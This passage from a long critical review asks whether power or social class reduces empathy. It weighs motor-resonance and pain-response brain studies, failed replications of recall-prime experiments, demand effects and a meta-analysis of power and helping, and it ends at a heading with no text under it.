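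A different kind of reverse causation could produce the same pattern. Placing oneself on a ladder is a social judgment, and people who miss signs of boredom or disapproval may overestimate their rank. Lee and colleagues found that, among people who claimed the same class, those who ranked themselves higher were worse at reading emotions. They take this as evidence that subjective status matters, but the same result would appear if people who read emotions poorly overestimated their rank.

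There is slightly more evidence about helping. Wu and colleagues found that the positive link between class and helping also held for children, whose own helpfulness cannot explain their parents' income. This counts against the idea that the link exists simply because helpful people do better in life. But parents may pass on both money and a habit of helping, and schools in rich districts may organize more volunteering, so money itself could still have very little effect.

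Experiments on felt rank avoid these problems only by studying something much smaller than class. People who compare themselves with a billionaire don't lose their savings or have to rely on relatives for childcare. A more informative study would test the same people before and after a large change in income, ideally one they did nothing to cause.

### Class, power and safety

Even a proven effect of class would not be an effect of power, since people can have high class without power, or power without high class. Deveney and colleagues still introduce their research on class with a theory about power, and Batruch and colleagues include a sense of power among their nine measures of class. Lee and colleagues treated class and power separately. Among people of the same subjective rank, each extra point on a scale of felt power was associated with about 2.1 percentage points fewer correct answers,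 and rank was still associated with accuracy among people who felt equally powerful. So subjective rank and felt power seem to be different things, even when people are only describing themselves.

Higher class also tends to bring money and education, which power need not. Money makes it easier to help, so a rich person may give more while caring no more than anyone else. Education makes people better at taking tests, including tests of emotion. Either effect could hide a real loss of concern or attention, but a study that adjusts for both money and education may remove most of what makes up class.

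The part of class closest to power is probably personal power, since people with money need fewer favors and have more say over their own lives. Batruch and colleagues confirmed that higher-class people feel more in control in all of the four countries except India. But money brings safety as well as independence. Piff and colleagues proposed in 2010 that lower-class people care more, and mentioned fewer resources, greater exposure to threat and less personal control together. So we could not tell from a class difference in compassion whether people care because they need others or because they can be harmed.

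Two of Batruch's results come closer to Rousseau's argument, and neither helps it much. Rousseau thought the rich lacked pity because they never expected to be poor. In France, Switzerland and India, people with more education did expect less change in how lives turn out, such as a millionaire going bankrupt. Yet in those same countries the main analysis found no reliable class difference in compassion. (The first finding is fragile, because five of the nine measures of class reversed it when the researchers combined all four countries.)

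Piff and colleagues had proposed that lower-class people turn to their communities when they face an unstable future, while higher-class people turn to money. But Batruch and colleagues' other finding was that the prospect of instability did not make lower-class people more communal, and made higher-class people less communal. Turning to one's community is a way of coping and differs from pity, so Rousseau could still be right about pity. But he expected comfortable people to become kinder once they felt their comfort might not last, and here they seem to have drawn back from other people.

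## 2013 to 2025: motor resonance and brain responses to pain

People can flatter themselves on questionnaires, and a student may do badly on a test of faces out of boredom. To avoid both problems, some researchers measured people's brain responses while they watched somebody else. One experiment measured how people's motor systems responded to a video of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. Keltner discussed it in broader terms, telling National Public Radio that "power diminishes all varieties of empathy," according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*.

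### Measuring motor resonance

Researchers usually attribute motor resonance to a "mirror system" of brain areas that are active both when a person performs an action, such as picking up a cup, and when that person watches someone else do it.

*Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram* (Farwaha and Obhi, 2019) describes the usual method. The experimenter holds a magnetic coil steady over the part of the left motor cortex that controls the right hand. A brief magnetic pulse excites the neurons there, a muscle at the base of the thumb twitches, and electrodes on the skin record the size of the twitch. The twitch is larger when the motor cortex is already more excitable.

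The experimenter gives 30 pulses while the person looks at a cross on a screen, then 30 more while the person watches the ball video, timed to the moments when the hand squeezes hardest. Motor resonance is the percentage change in the average size of the twitch from the first set to the second. If the average grows from 1 millivolt to 1.15, resonance is 15 percent.

Strictly, a larger twitch counts as resonance only if it occurs in the muscles that the watched action uses, because a person who has become more alert might show larger twitches in every muscle. According to *Reflecting on mirror mechanisms*, a strong pulse can directly excite the nerve fibers that leave the motor cortex, so resonance should be easier to see with weak pulses. In *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans*, clear resonance appeared only when the watched hand grasped another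 hand, and only 200 milliseconds after the action began.

### Power and a rubber ball

Sukhvinder Obhi, a neuroscientist then at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, became interested in power through research on mimicry. In a 2019 interview with Howard Kaplan, Obhi said that people who feel powerful tend not to copy the gestures of less powerful people, while those who feel powerless copy powerful people quite a lot. Obhi's team suspected that the mirror system produces this copying, so they decided to test whether power also changes motor resonance.

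Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Obhi published the experiment online in 2013 and in print as *Power changes how the brain responds to others* (2014). According to Wilfrid Laurier University's press release, *Laurier-led study helps explain why the boss ignores you* (2013), they randomly assigned 45 people to three groups. The high-power and low-power groups did the recall task, and the neutral group wrote about the previous day. All three then watched the ball video. The high-power group showed less resonance than the low-power group. The neutral group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, as the Association for Psychological Science notes.

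The experiment therefore can't show whether power lowered resonance or powerlessness raised it. With 15 people per group, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if d was a little over 1, so it could easily have missed a real difference from the neutral group. An experiment that small also tends to exaggerate any effect it detects. Obhi's laboratory has compared powerful, neutral and powerless people on another measure, activity in the left front of the brain, which researchers associate with approach. Obhi told Kaplan that this activity was fairly high in neutral people as well as powerful ones, and that the difference seemed to come from the people with low power.

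In the press release, Obhi attributed the result to dependence. Someone who controls resources may not need to build rapport with a subordinate, but the subordinate needs goodwill to get those resources. This explanation resembles the theories of Fiske and of Magee and Smith, and it does not involve safety from harm. Obhi also suggested two ideas that the experiment did not test: the effect might explain why some chief executives ignore their employees, and it could be larger in people who are reminded of their power every day.

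### From resonance to empathy

A twitching hand muscle has been treated as evidence about empathy because it is thought to reflect activity in the watcher's mirror system. In a radio report on WSHU's website (2013), Obhi explained that watching somebody pick up a cup of coffee activates what would be active in the watcher's brain if the watcher were picking it up, including the intention, so the watcher can work out that the other person wants a drink. The report described people with a more active mirror system as empathizing. But knowing that someone wants coffee is at most a simple kind of perspective-taking, which is very different from being sorry that they have scalded themselves.

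*Empathic Dimensions Influence Motor Resonance Magnitude During Transitive but Not Intransitive Action* (Guidali, Franca and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people with more resonance are more empathic. The researchers compared the resonance of 160 people from their own earlier experiments with those people's answers to a standard questionnaire, which separately scores perspective-taking, imagining oneself into fiction, empathic concern and personal distress. Half the participants had watched a finger move sideways, and the other half had watched a hand close on nothing, on a bottle and on another person's hand.

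| Action watched | Average resonance | Score that predicted it | Variation explained by all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger moving sideways | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| Hand closing on nothing | 15% | None | 2%, not reliable |
| Hand grasping a bottle | 10% | Perspective-taking | 12% |
| Hand grasping a hand | 9% | Empathic concern | 9% |

Guidali and colleagues also recorded from a second hand muscle. Twitches grew more in the muscle they were studying, as expected if this was resonance. Resonance was only weakly related to how empathic people said they were. Of the 16 possible links between the four scores and four actions, two were reliable, and chance would produce about one. The researchers had not preregistered the analysis, and they had already looked for such links in one of the experiments they reused. The link with concern is the more convincing (p = .003), but it still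 needs to be tested on new people.

A hand squeezing a ball resembles a hand grasping a bottle more than a hand grasping another hand. If the 2025 results are right, resonance to the ball video would reflect perspective-taking, and there is no good evidence that it would reflect concern. The link with perspective-taking was also weak (standardized coefficient .30). If power lowered resonance by a full standard deviation, and temporary changes in resonance worked like lasting differences between people, we would expect perspective-taking scores to fall by only about 0.3 standard deviations.

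It is unclear how closely motor resonance is tied even to simpler behavior. Hogeveen (2010), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Motor Resonance and Nonconscious Mimicry*, found only a moderate correlation between resonance and how much people copied others, and concluded that resonance may not be enough to produce mimicry. Galang (2020), in *Pain Observation, Empathy, and the Sensorimotor System*, found that when people watched videos of a needle stabbing a hand, their motor systems became more active and they reacted faster afterward. But in an experiment that measured this activity with brain waves, people with larger increases did not reliably react faster.

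### Instagram followers and automatic imitation

Farwaha and Obhi looked for the same pattern in people's existing rank, or at least their rank on Instagram. They had 38 students log in and write down how many accounts followed them and how many they followed. Those with more followers than accounts they followed counted as leaders, and those with fewer as followers. (No leader had even twice as many, so these were not celebrities.)

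While they watched the ball video, the followers' twitches grew by an average of 13.9 percent and the leaders' shrank by 26.2 percent. The difference between the groups had a d of 1.15. The researchers dropped ten students whose recordings were too poor and one with an extreme result, which left 13 leaders and 14 followers. With so few people, the true d could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 2.

If the leaders had merely resonated less than the followers, their twitches should have stayed near the baseline, but they fell by a quarter. Perhaps the leaders' motor cortex became less excitable during the session, for instance because they were getting sleepy. Farwaha and Obhi could not check this because they measured the baseline only at the start, a limitation they note the 2014 experiment on power shared. They also recorded from only one muscle, and accept that they therefore can't strictly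 call the difference motor resonance. When they split the session into halves, the leaders' averages were close to zero and the followers' were 40 and 69 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the first set.

If power or status makes people resonate less, it should also make them imitate less. Researchers test this by having people lift their index finger when they see a "1" and their middle finger when they see a "2", while a hand on the screen lifts the same finger or the other one. People respond more slowly when the hand lifts the other finger, and the delay measures how much seeing the movement interferes with their own.

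*Exploring Online and Offline Social Hierarchies* (Farwaha, 2021) reports that this interference was smaller in people with more power or higher socioeconomic status. Participants in these studies were adults over 30 from the local community rather than students. Instagram leaders also showed less interference than followers, and copied a partner's gestures less during an online conversation. Farwaha describes similar evidence from a 2016 study by Varnum, Blais and Brewer, who used brain waves to estimate motor activity while students watched a hand open and close. Students of lower socioeconomic status showed more motor activity.

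Farmer, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements*, found no such effect in any of five experiments. In the first, participants learned that one woman was a successful actor and another an unsuccessful waitress, and the two women's finger movements interfered with the participants' own about equally. The fifth used the recall prime with 146 students, more than three times as many people as in the 2014 study, and the delay was nearly the same after recalling power as after recalling powerlessness. An effect larger than about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction would fit the data badly.

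Farmer's fifth experiment may have measured distraction by the wrong finger as much as imitation. On half the trials, the finger on the screen changed color without moving, and the delay was about as large on those trials as when the finger moved.

But students in the experiment who had recalled power responded more slowly to everything, averaging 477 milliseconds compared with 424 in the neutral group. Farmer and colleagues suggest that these students may have been less motivated. This might help explain the 2014 result. If recalling power makes people pay less attention to a dull screen, it could also weaken their response to a video of a hand squeezing a ball, whether or not it changes how they respond to people.

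The 2014 experiment and Farwaha's studies all came from Obhi's laboratory, and Farmer's experiments in London and San Diego did not reproduce the effect on imitation. But two of Farmer's co-authors, Carr and Winkielman, had found in an earlier experiment with Oveis that power did change how people mirrored facial expressions. The effect was more selective than a general loss of mirroring, because powerful people returned the smiles of people with little power but not those of other powerful people.

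### Brain waves while watching pain

Watching a person in pain is much closer to what Aristotle and Rousseau had in mind than watching a ball. Several researchers have measured brain waves in people looking at pictures of injured hands and feet. Electrodes on the scalp pick up changes in voltage, which the researchers average over many pictures to reveal a series of peaks. They label these P or N, for positive or negative, and number them roughly in order. They usually take the earlier peaks to reflect fast, automatic reactions, and a later one, P3, to reflect a more deliberate evaluation of the picture.

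In *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain*, Xueling Ma and colleagues had students do the recall task and then rate how painful each pictured situation looked. They analyzed 38 people, 19 who had recalled power and 19 who had recalled lacking it. Painful pictures produced different P2 and P3 peaks from harmless ones, so the students' brains did respond to pain. To test whether power weakened this response, they compared the gap between painful and harmless pictures in the two groups. They did not find a difference between the groups' gaps (an interaction) at any of the four peaks they examined. The students who had recalled power also did not rate the painful pictures as less painful (5.94 out of 9, against 5.60 for those who had recalled lacking it).

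This doesn't establish that power has no effect. With 19 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and Ma and colleagues say the experiment was probably too small. At the P3 stage, the groups' gaps differed by about 0.5 standard deviations, which is compatible with no effect or with a large one.

Ma and colleagues conclude instead that power tends to strengthen early processing of all the pictures, because a very early peak was larger in the powerful group. But that result was not quite significant (p = .06), and it applied equally to harmless and painful pictures. At best, it suggests that the powerful students were paying more attention to the screen, which is the opposite of what Farmer's reaction times suggest.

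A 2021 experiment by Galang and colleagues, from Obhi's laboratory, goes more directly against the popular claim. They used a double-blind version of the recall task, in which neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who was in which group, so expectations were less likely to affect the result. Participants then looked at pictures of hands and decided whether each was in pain.

An early peak, which the researchers associate with the first emotional reaction, was larger for painful pictures in both groups. The P3 was larger for painful pictures only in the people who had recalled having power, so if anything the powerless group responded less. Galang and colleagues tentatively suggest that power does not affect the initial reaction, and that lacking power may change how people evaluate what they have seen. The P3 result needs repeating, because an effect that is reliable in only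 one group may still be about the same size in both.

Pain might also be too striking a sight for power to make much difference. Ma and colleagues consider this possibility because Paulmann and Uskul's 2017 experiment with emotional voices had a different result. People who had recalled having power and people who had recalled lacking it differed in how their brain waves responded to emotion.

Of the studies that Ma and colleagues cite, *Social class affects neural empathic responses* (2015) best fits the popular claim. Varnum and colleagues found that people of higher social class had weaker brain responses to other people's pain. Like the other research on class, this can't show that power was responsible. The result need not contradict the pooled questionnaires in which higher-class people reported slightly more compassion, because those asked about concern rather than sharing pain.

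### Giving orders and passing them on

Experiments that only show people photographs of strangers' hands leave out most of what powerful people do. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) gave participants a real decision about someone else's pain. They recruited 40 people in pairs of strangers. In each pair, one person lay in a brain scanner and could earn a little money each time the other received a real, mildly painful electric shock to the hand.

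In some rounds, the person in the scanner was a commander, who chose freely whether to order a shock. In others, they were an intermediary, who passed on the experimenter's order. A third party carried out the order, and the person in the scanner watched what happened to the victim. The researchers had expected intermediaries to respond less to the victim's pain than commanders, partly because of the 2021 result that recalling power strengthened the response.

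Activity in brain regions linked to empathy was equally low in both roles, and lower than in people from an earlier experiment who delivered the shocks themselves. That earlier research also found that people who delivered a shock under orders responded less to the victim's pain than people who chose to deliver it. Both giving and obeying orders can therefore be associated with a weaker response.

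Commanders had more power than intermediaries but did not respond less. In both roles, somebody else delivered the shock. A general may be less troubled by a bombing than the pilot because the general did not drop the bomb, in which case a clerk who typed the order would also be less troubled. Powerful people do more of their harm through others, which could make them less sensitive in practice even if power had no direct effect on empathy.

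However, the comparison with people who delivered the shocks themselves was not randomized, because those people took part in a different experiment. Caspar and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 40 participants from the brain analysis because they had ordered or passed on fewer than five shocks in at least one condition, too few to give a reliable signal. The 23 who remained after other exclusions had been fairly willing to hurt a stranger for a small amount of money.

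In a second study, which measured brain waves, Caspar and colleagues also varied who carried out the orders. The P3 response to the victim's pain was larger when a robot delivered the shock than when a person did. Perhaps people who command a robot feel they have nobody to share the blame with. But commanders and intermediaries did not differ in their sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action, so shared responsibility does not yet explain the results very well.

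### Does power damage the brain's empathy?

None of these experiments tested for a lasting injury, which the word "damage" suggests. The recall prime takes about ten minutes, and no one scanned managers before and after a promotion. Obhi doesn't describe the effect as permanent. In the interview with Kaplan, Obhi said that a middle manager can be the least powerful person in one meeting and the most powerful in the next, and recommended mindfulness to help powerful people avoid the bad effects. Keltner likewise said that powerful people can learn to regain their compassion.

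There isn't much support for a temporary loss of empathy either. The best evidence is the 2014 experiment, in which 45 people watched a ball, but its high-power group did not differ reliably from the neutral group. The experiments on pain are more relevant, and neither Ma's nor Galang's found a weaker response in people who had recalled having power. Those two experiments are too small to rule out a modest loss, but they give no good reason to believe in one.

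Even if a larger study found a clear loss of response, that might not mean a loss of empathy. Galang's thesis raises the question of whether such responses to pain reflect empathy or just arousal. As with reported distress, a person could have a strong response and little concern, or the reverse. Nobody in these experiments could comfort the person in pain. Caspar's commanders could spare the victim, but the brain analysis excluded many of those who usually did.

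The experiments provide even less evidence about safety. The pictures showed injuries, such as a finger shut in a door, that could happen to students in either group, including those who had just written about being in charge. Caspar's participants had even more reason to expect the victim's misfortune, because the two members of each pair took turns in the roles. Every commander had either just been the victim or was about to be, which is nearly the situation in which Aristotle expected pity. Their brains still responded less than those of people who had delivered the shocks themselves. The experiment had no group of commanders who knew they would never receive a shock, so it can't show whether being exposed to the same pain made any difference. Luo and Schnall's studies of power and pain bear more directly on that question.

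## 2016 to 2026: repeated experiments and pooled results

Many of the experiments on power and empathy tested fewer than 100 people, and their results conflict. Researchers have repeated at least three of the experiments in which power reduced empathy and found no reliable effect overall in any of them. They have also raised doubts about the recall prime, which most of this research depends on.

### The sarcastic email with 2,969 people

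*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) tested whether students who take part in experiments late in the semester give worse data. Twenty teams at American and Canadian universities ran the same ten published studies, and the organizers added a sample of online workers. One of the studies was the 2006 experiment in which students judged how a friend would take a sarcastic email about a restaurant. The organizers asked the original researchers for materials and advice.

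In the table below, a higher score means that people expected the friend to take the email as sincere.

| | People | Recalled having power | Recalled lacking power | d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2006 | 42 | 3.74 | 4.84 | 0.77 (0.12 to 1.41) |
| Repeat, 2016 | 2,969 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 0.03 (−0.04 to 0.10) |

Even if the true effect were at the top of the new interval, a randomly chosen high-power person would be more prone to the mistake than a randomly chosen low-power person only 53 percent of the time. The original experiment implied a figure of about 70 percent. Only one of the 21 samples showed a significant effect in the predicted direction.

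The original experiment was too small to measure an effect of ordinary size. If its 42 students were split evenly, the gap between the two group averages would have a standard error of about √(2/21), or 0.31 standard deviations. A gap must be about twice its standard error to be significant, which here means at least 0.62. The true effect would have to be about 0.88 to give the experiment an 80 percent chance of a significant result. If the true effect were 0.2, the experiment would find a significant result in the predicted direction about 9 percent of the time, and any such result would overstate the effect at least threefold. The repeat had a standard error of about 0.04 and could reliably detect an effect of 0.1.

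The averages suggest that the original result came from the powerless students of 2006, because the powerful students that year scored almost exactly the same as both groups in the repeat. The 21 powerless students may have happened to read email unusually carefully, or remembering a bad boss may really have made them more alert. Comparing averages from different universities and years is risky, but these don't suggest that having power made anyone do worse.

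The conditions of the repeat don't seem to explain its failure to support the original finding. The session lasted about half an hour and included many other tasks, and 37 percent of participants failed an easily missed test of whether they had read the instructions. But the effect of power did not depend on when in the session people did the task, how much they wrote about their memory, or whether they passed the attention test. The same participants also showed a large Stroop effect (they were slower to name the color of a word when the word spelled out a different color), which suggests they were paying at least some attention.

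Ebersole and colleagues reproduced only three of the ten original effects, but they caution that this is not a fair estimate of how often findings in psychology are wrong, because they deliberately included some effects they thought might be fragile. They also tested just one measure of perspective-taking, so power could still affect other kinds. But the experiment people most often repeat to support the idea that power affects perspective-taking would no longer be a reason to believe it.

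### Drawing the E again, and rating concern again

Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in which students drew a capital E on their foreheads. They ran it once in person and then adapted it for online samples in the United States and Britain. Only the American online results leaned in the predicted direction. Across all three samples, the odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33.

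An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. In 2006, the odds of drawing the E for oneself were 8 to 16 among students who recalled power and 4 to 29 among the others, a ratio of about 3.6. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk don't state which group's odds they put on top. If they put the power group's odds on the bottom, inverting their result to match the 2006 ratio would make it 1.18, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.82. The original ratio of 3.6 is far outside the interval either way.

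The two results are still compatible, because the original estimate was imprecise, with an interval from about 0.9 to 14. A modest effect would fit both. The repeat is reported only in a conference abstract without sample sizes, but its interval is narrow enough that it must have included at least about 300 people, compared with 57 in the original.

The third repeat, in 2025, tested Woltin and colleagues' finding that powerless people report more concern for others. It showed no significant difference. It had 136 people in the powerful group and 129 in the powerless group, slightly more than the preregistered plan called for, which gave it an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect size (d) of about 0.35. The original experiment with word fragments, which had 36 men, reported a d of about 0.8. An effect that large is therefore very unlikely, but the repeat could easily have missed a d of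 0.2.

### How powerful does the recall prime make people feel?

If writing about power barely makes people feel powerful, a failed replication may be better evidence about the writing task than about power. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) ran into this problem in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, which repeated a study unrelated to empathy. Burgmer and Englich had reported that recalling power made people much better at golf putting and darts (d of about 0.7 for each). Cusack and colleagues ran the putting experiment twice, then an online task in which people traced a drawing while seeing their movements reversed. Across 603 people, they found a d of 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22.

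In the first putting experiment, 73 students wrote about either having power over someone or an ordinary interaction from the previous day. Readers who did not know the study's purpose rated how much power the students seemed to have, giving averages of 5.43 out of 8 for the power essays and 1.25 for the others. The students' own ratings of how much in charge they had felt in those situations averaged 3.53 and 3.27 out of 5, a d of only 0.22. In the second experiment, the same question gave a d of 0.77.

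The question was about the remembered situation, so even the larger figure doesn't show that anyone felt powerful while putting. The small gap in the first experiment may mean that people usually feel fairly in charge of their everyday dealings. That would fit what Leach and colleagues found: people who recalled controlling others remembered having about as much say over their own fate as people who recalled buying groceries.

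A weak prime could miss a real effect of feeling powerful. Guo and Yun, who did ask how people felt at that moment, found that the recall task changed felt power by a d of 0.55. Suppose the task had the same effect on the people who judged the sarcastic email, and could affect their judgments only by changing how powerful they felt. The upper limit of 0.10 in that repeat would then allow each standard deviation of felt power to change judgments by up to 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18 standard deviations. That effect would be small but might matter in someone who feels very powerful for years. But the same calculation for the original d of 0.77 gives 1.4 standard deviations, which is hard to believe.

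### What experimenters believe and participants guess

The experimenter may cause some of the effects attributed to primes. In *The role of experimenter belief in social priming*, Gilder and Heerey (2018) first ran an experiment in which the experimenters did not know which group each participant was in. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters’ Expectations May Shape Priming Results*, they called some participants the "boss" and others an "employee" and gave both the same extra responsibility. The label made no difference to scores on an attention test.

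Gilder and Heerey then ran four more experiments in which they deceived the experimenters. An experimenter typed in whether a participant should unscramble sentences about high or low power, but the computer did the opposite half the time. Participants' behavior on later tasks, such as taking risks, depended on the prime the experimenter thought they had received, not the one they had actually received. Participants also found experimenters friendlier and more trustworthy when the experimenters believed the participant had received the high-power prime, so the experimenters had probably behaved differently without noticing.

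Unscrambling sentences is a subtle prime that sometimes doesn't make people feel powerful, so its small effect here isn't surprising. More worryingly, experimenters' beliefs alone could produce differences that look like effects of power. This would help explain why laboratories got opposite results on empathic accuracy, if the experimenters in each expected what they found, but there is no direct evidence that this happened. A computer gave Ebersole's participants the task, which left experimenters much less room to influence them.

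Participants can also work out the hypothesis. Someone who has just written about being the boss and is then asked how sensitive she is to other people's feelings may suspect that the researchers expect bosses to be insensitive. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, compared the usual priming with giving people actual control over a resource. Their online study measured willingness to take risks in 1,632 participants. Priming made people more likely to guess the hypothesis, and so did asking them, before measuring the outcome, how powerful they felt.

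In one study, power slightly increased the risks people said they would take but had no significant effect on either of two choices with real consequences. The study did not measure empathy, but much of the evidence that power lowers concern comes from questionnaires in which people describe themselves, and their answers have no real consequences. Asking participants how powerful they feel, to check that the prime worked, may also reveal the hypothesis to them. It seems better to ask at the end, or to check the prime on separate people.

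### Which group changes?

Before 2015, most researchers could not tell whether their results came from power or from powerlessness. Schaerer and colleagues examined 399 studies from 153 articles and recorded which groups each study compared.

| Groups compared | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High and low power | 257 | 64.4% |
| High power and neutral | 71 | 17.8% |
| High power, low power and neutral | 68 | 17.0% |
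| Low power and neutral | 3 | 0.8% |

The researchers credited the result to high power in about half of the studies in the first row, and to low power in only 6 percent.

When researchers include all three groups, low power sometimes turns out to be responsible for the difference. Galang and Obhi (2019), in *Social power and frontal alpha asymmetry*, measured brain activity during the recall task and found this for the activity that researchers associate with approach. That activity relates to motivation, not empathy, so the result shows only that low power can be what causes a difference in the recall task.

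Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Psychological science's preoccupation with the powerful* that studies tend to overestimate the effect of high power when they compare powerful people only with a neutral group and not with a low-power group. The face-reading experiment of 2006 may therefore have exaggerated the harm that power does.

Schaerer and colleagues (2018) argue that any unequal relationship makes people think about what they can get from each other, a possibility that most of this research would miss. An employer sees an employee as a source of labor, and the employee sees the employer as a source of income, while two colleagues of equal rank may have less reason to think this way. In their experiments, people with low power took less action than people with high power, but they treated others as tools as much as people with high power did.

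If the same were true of concern, inequality could make both sides less caring, and a comparison between them would show no difference. The repeats of the email experiment and of Woltin's study compared high power only with low power, so they can't rule this out, but they count against the usual claim that the powerful care less than the powerless.

### Replies from defenders of the recall prime

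Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, argue that the recall prime works when people can easily remember a time they had power. A person who struggles to remember one may conclude that she isn't powerful. Galinsky, who helped develop the prime, co-wrote the paper.

In three online experiments, researchers asked people to recall having or lacking power, measured an outcome, and then asked how easy the memory had been to retrieve. The table shows how much recalling power changed each outcome, in points on its scale. "Easy" and "hard" mean one standard deviation above and below the average ease.

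| Outcome | People | Easy | Average | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling confident (1 to 7) | 97 | 1.17 | 0.56 | −0.05 |
| Delaying when a landlord asks one to move out (1 to 10) | 146 | 1.65 | 0.30 | −1.05 |
| Finding it acceptable to speed (1 to 7) | 100 | 1.34 | 0.32 | −0.70 |

In all three experiments, power had a clear effect only when the memory came easily. In a fourth experiment, with 202 people, Lammers and colleagues tried to control how easy recall was directly, by asking for either two memories or eight, and reported the same pattern.

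The pattern is an awkward defense of the prime. For people who found the task about as easy as average, recalling power had no reliable effect on disobedience or speeding. A researcher who used the prime in the ordinary way should therefore expect little or no effect on two of the three outcomes, none of which was empathy. People also rated ease after answering the main questions, so someone who had just described herself as confident might have been more inclined to say that remembering was easy.

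This doesn't seem to explain the failed email experiment. Ebersole and colleagues found no more variation between the 21 samples than chance would produce. If the experiment had failed because participants found it harder to remember having power than the students of 2006 had, the effect would presumably have varied between samples. The online workers were 35 years old on average and the students 19, so the workers had had many more years in which to be in charge of something.

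Another possible defense is that some people recall the wrong sort of event. In *The Hidden Effects of Recalling Secrets*, Slepian, Masicampo and Galinsky ran three studies with about 3,000 people in total and found that a recall task about secrets affected only participants whose memories fitted the instructions. Memories of power might have a similar problem. But discarding people whose memories don't fit may leave groups that are no longer comparable. When Cusack and colleagues removed golfers whose essays did not match their group, the powerful group's small advantage reversed in one experiment and shrank in the other.

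### Giving people real control

Some of the prime's users now agree that psychologists should rely on it less. In *Contextualizing social power research within organizational behavior*, Schaerer, Lee and colleagues (2018), again including Galinsky, observe that much recent research used experiments in "context-poor settings", while real organizations are more complex. People who think that power damages empathy can reasonably argue that a few minutes of writing is a poor substitute for running a department.

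Khademi and colleagues offer a practical alternative. In each group of seven people, one person, the allocator, divided lottery tickets among five receivers and could not keep any, while the seventh person watched. The instructions never mentioned power. The allocator actually controlled something others wanted, so the researchers did not need to ask whether the allocator felt powerful.

This design could also separate kinds of power that the recall task mixes together. The allocator and the observer received the same fixed payment and needed nothing from the others, so they were equally independent, but only the allocator controlled other people. Neither the observer nor the receivers controlled anybody, but the receivers depended on the allocator. If allocators cared less about receivers than observers did, control would be the likely cause. If observers cared less about other people than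 receivers did, that would suggest independence was the cause. The tickets didn't protect anybody from harm, so the design would need another group to test Aristotle's explanation.

Experiments that give participants real control also have weaknesses. Handing out lottery tickets to strangers may be no closer to running a department than writing about running one is. Allocators also have a duty to divide the tickets, and duties can make powerful people pay more attention, as happened with the professors in Overbeck and Park's study.

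### Pooled results on helping

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effects from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. The experiments had raised or lowered people's power and then measured helping, giving or cooperating. The analysis, which allowed for several effects coming from the same paper, found no significant overall effect of power on these behaviors.

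Their results are also relevant to the dispute about real control. They report effects as g, which is d with a small correction for sample size, and a positive g appears to mean that people with more power helped more. The average g was −0.10 in experiments that assigned people to positions, −0.03 in those that had people recall or imagine power, and −0.22 in those that used subtle cues such as words. All three intervals included zero, and the differences between the methods were not reliable. So there is no sign yet that assigned roles have a large effect on helping that recall experiments miss.

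Age, gender and culture also made no reliable difference. It didn't matter whether researchers observed the helping or asked people about it, and published and unpublished results did not differ reliably. Only two features of the experiments mattered.

| Feature | Effects | Average g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Others could see the help | 10 | 0.75 (0.32 to 1.17) |
| Others could not see it | 13 | −0.37 (−0.76 to 0.02) |
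| Visibility not specified | 83 | −0.11 (−0.27 to 0.06) |
| Appeal to the helper's own interests | 11 | 0.72 (0.33 to 1.12) |
| Appeal to the good of others | 6 | −0.07 (−0.43 to 0.30) |
| Type of appeal not specified | 89 | −0.13 (−0.32 to 0.06) |

Taken at face value, the results show that power makes people more helpful when helping benefits them. When nobody is watching, power may make them less helpful, although the interval just includes zero. This pattern would count against the idea that power makes people more caring, since a powerful person who gives only in public is probably thinking about their reputation. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern for social class, where richer people were more helpful mainly when others could see them help.

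But the result for visible helping depends on very few experiments. The ten effects come from four papers, and two of those papers seem to report the same experiments. An unpublished work by Yang Chi and an article by Yang and colleagues both list one experiment with 30 people per group and another with 45 per group, and the percentages of women match exactly. Those two papers supply four of the ten effects, which average about 1.5. The other six average about 0.6. If Zhu and colleagues had counted the experiments once, power would probably still be associated with more visible helping, but less strongly. Five of the ten effects also involved an appeal to the helper's own interests, so the effect of visibility is hard to separate from the effect of that appeal.

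The evidence on unseen helping has a different weakness. Six of the 13 effects come from experiments on cooperation, where people may refuse to cooperate because they don't care about their partner or because they expect the partner to cheat.

The published list of effects also contains errors. In about 20 of the 106 entries, the estimate is negative but the interval is centered on the same number with a positive sign. For example, one entry gives −0.88 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.14. The estimates may well be right. In one paper with three experiments, the estimates are −0.73, −0.83 and −0.84, and only the last has a positive interval. But if the intervals are right instead, the simple average of all 106 effects would rise by about 0.2, which could change Zhu and colleagues' main conclusion. Somebody should check these entries against the original papers.

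Individual results ranged widely, from −2.20 to 1.89, so power probably increases helping in some situations and reduces it in others, even though the average effect is near zero. Wei and Jiao's pooled results on approach and inhibition suggested the same. The near-zero average is evidence against a general loss of willingness to help, and weaker evidence against a general loss of concern.

### Findings that still need a repeat

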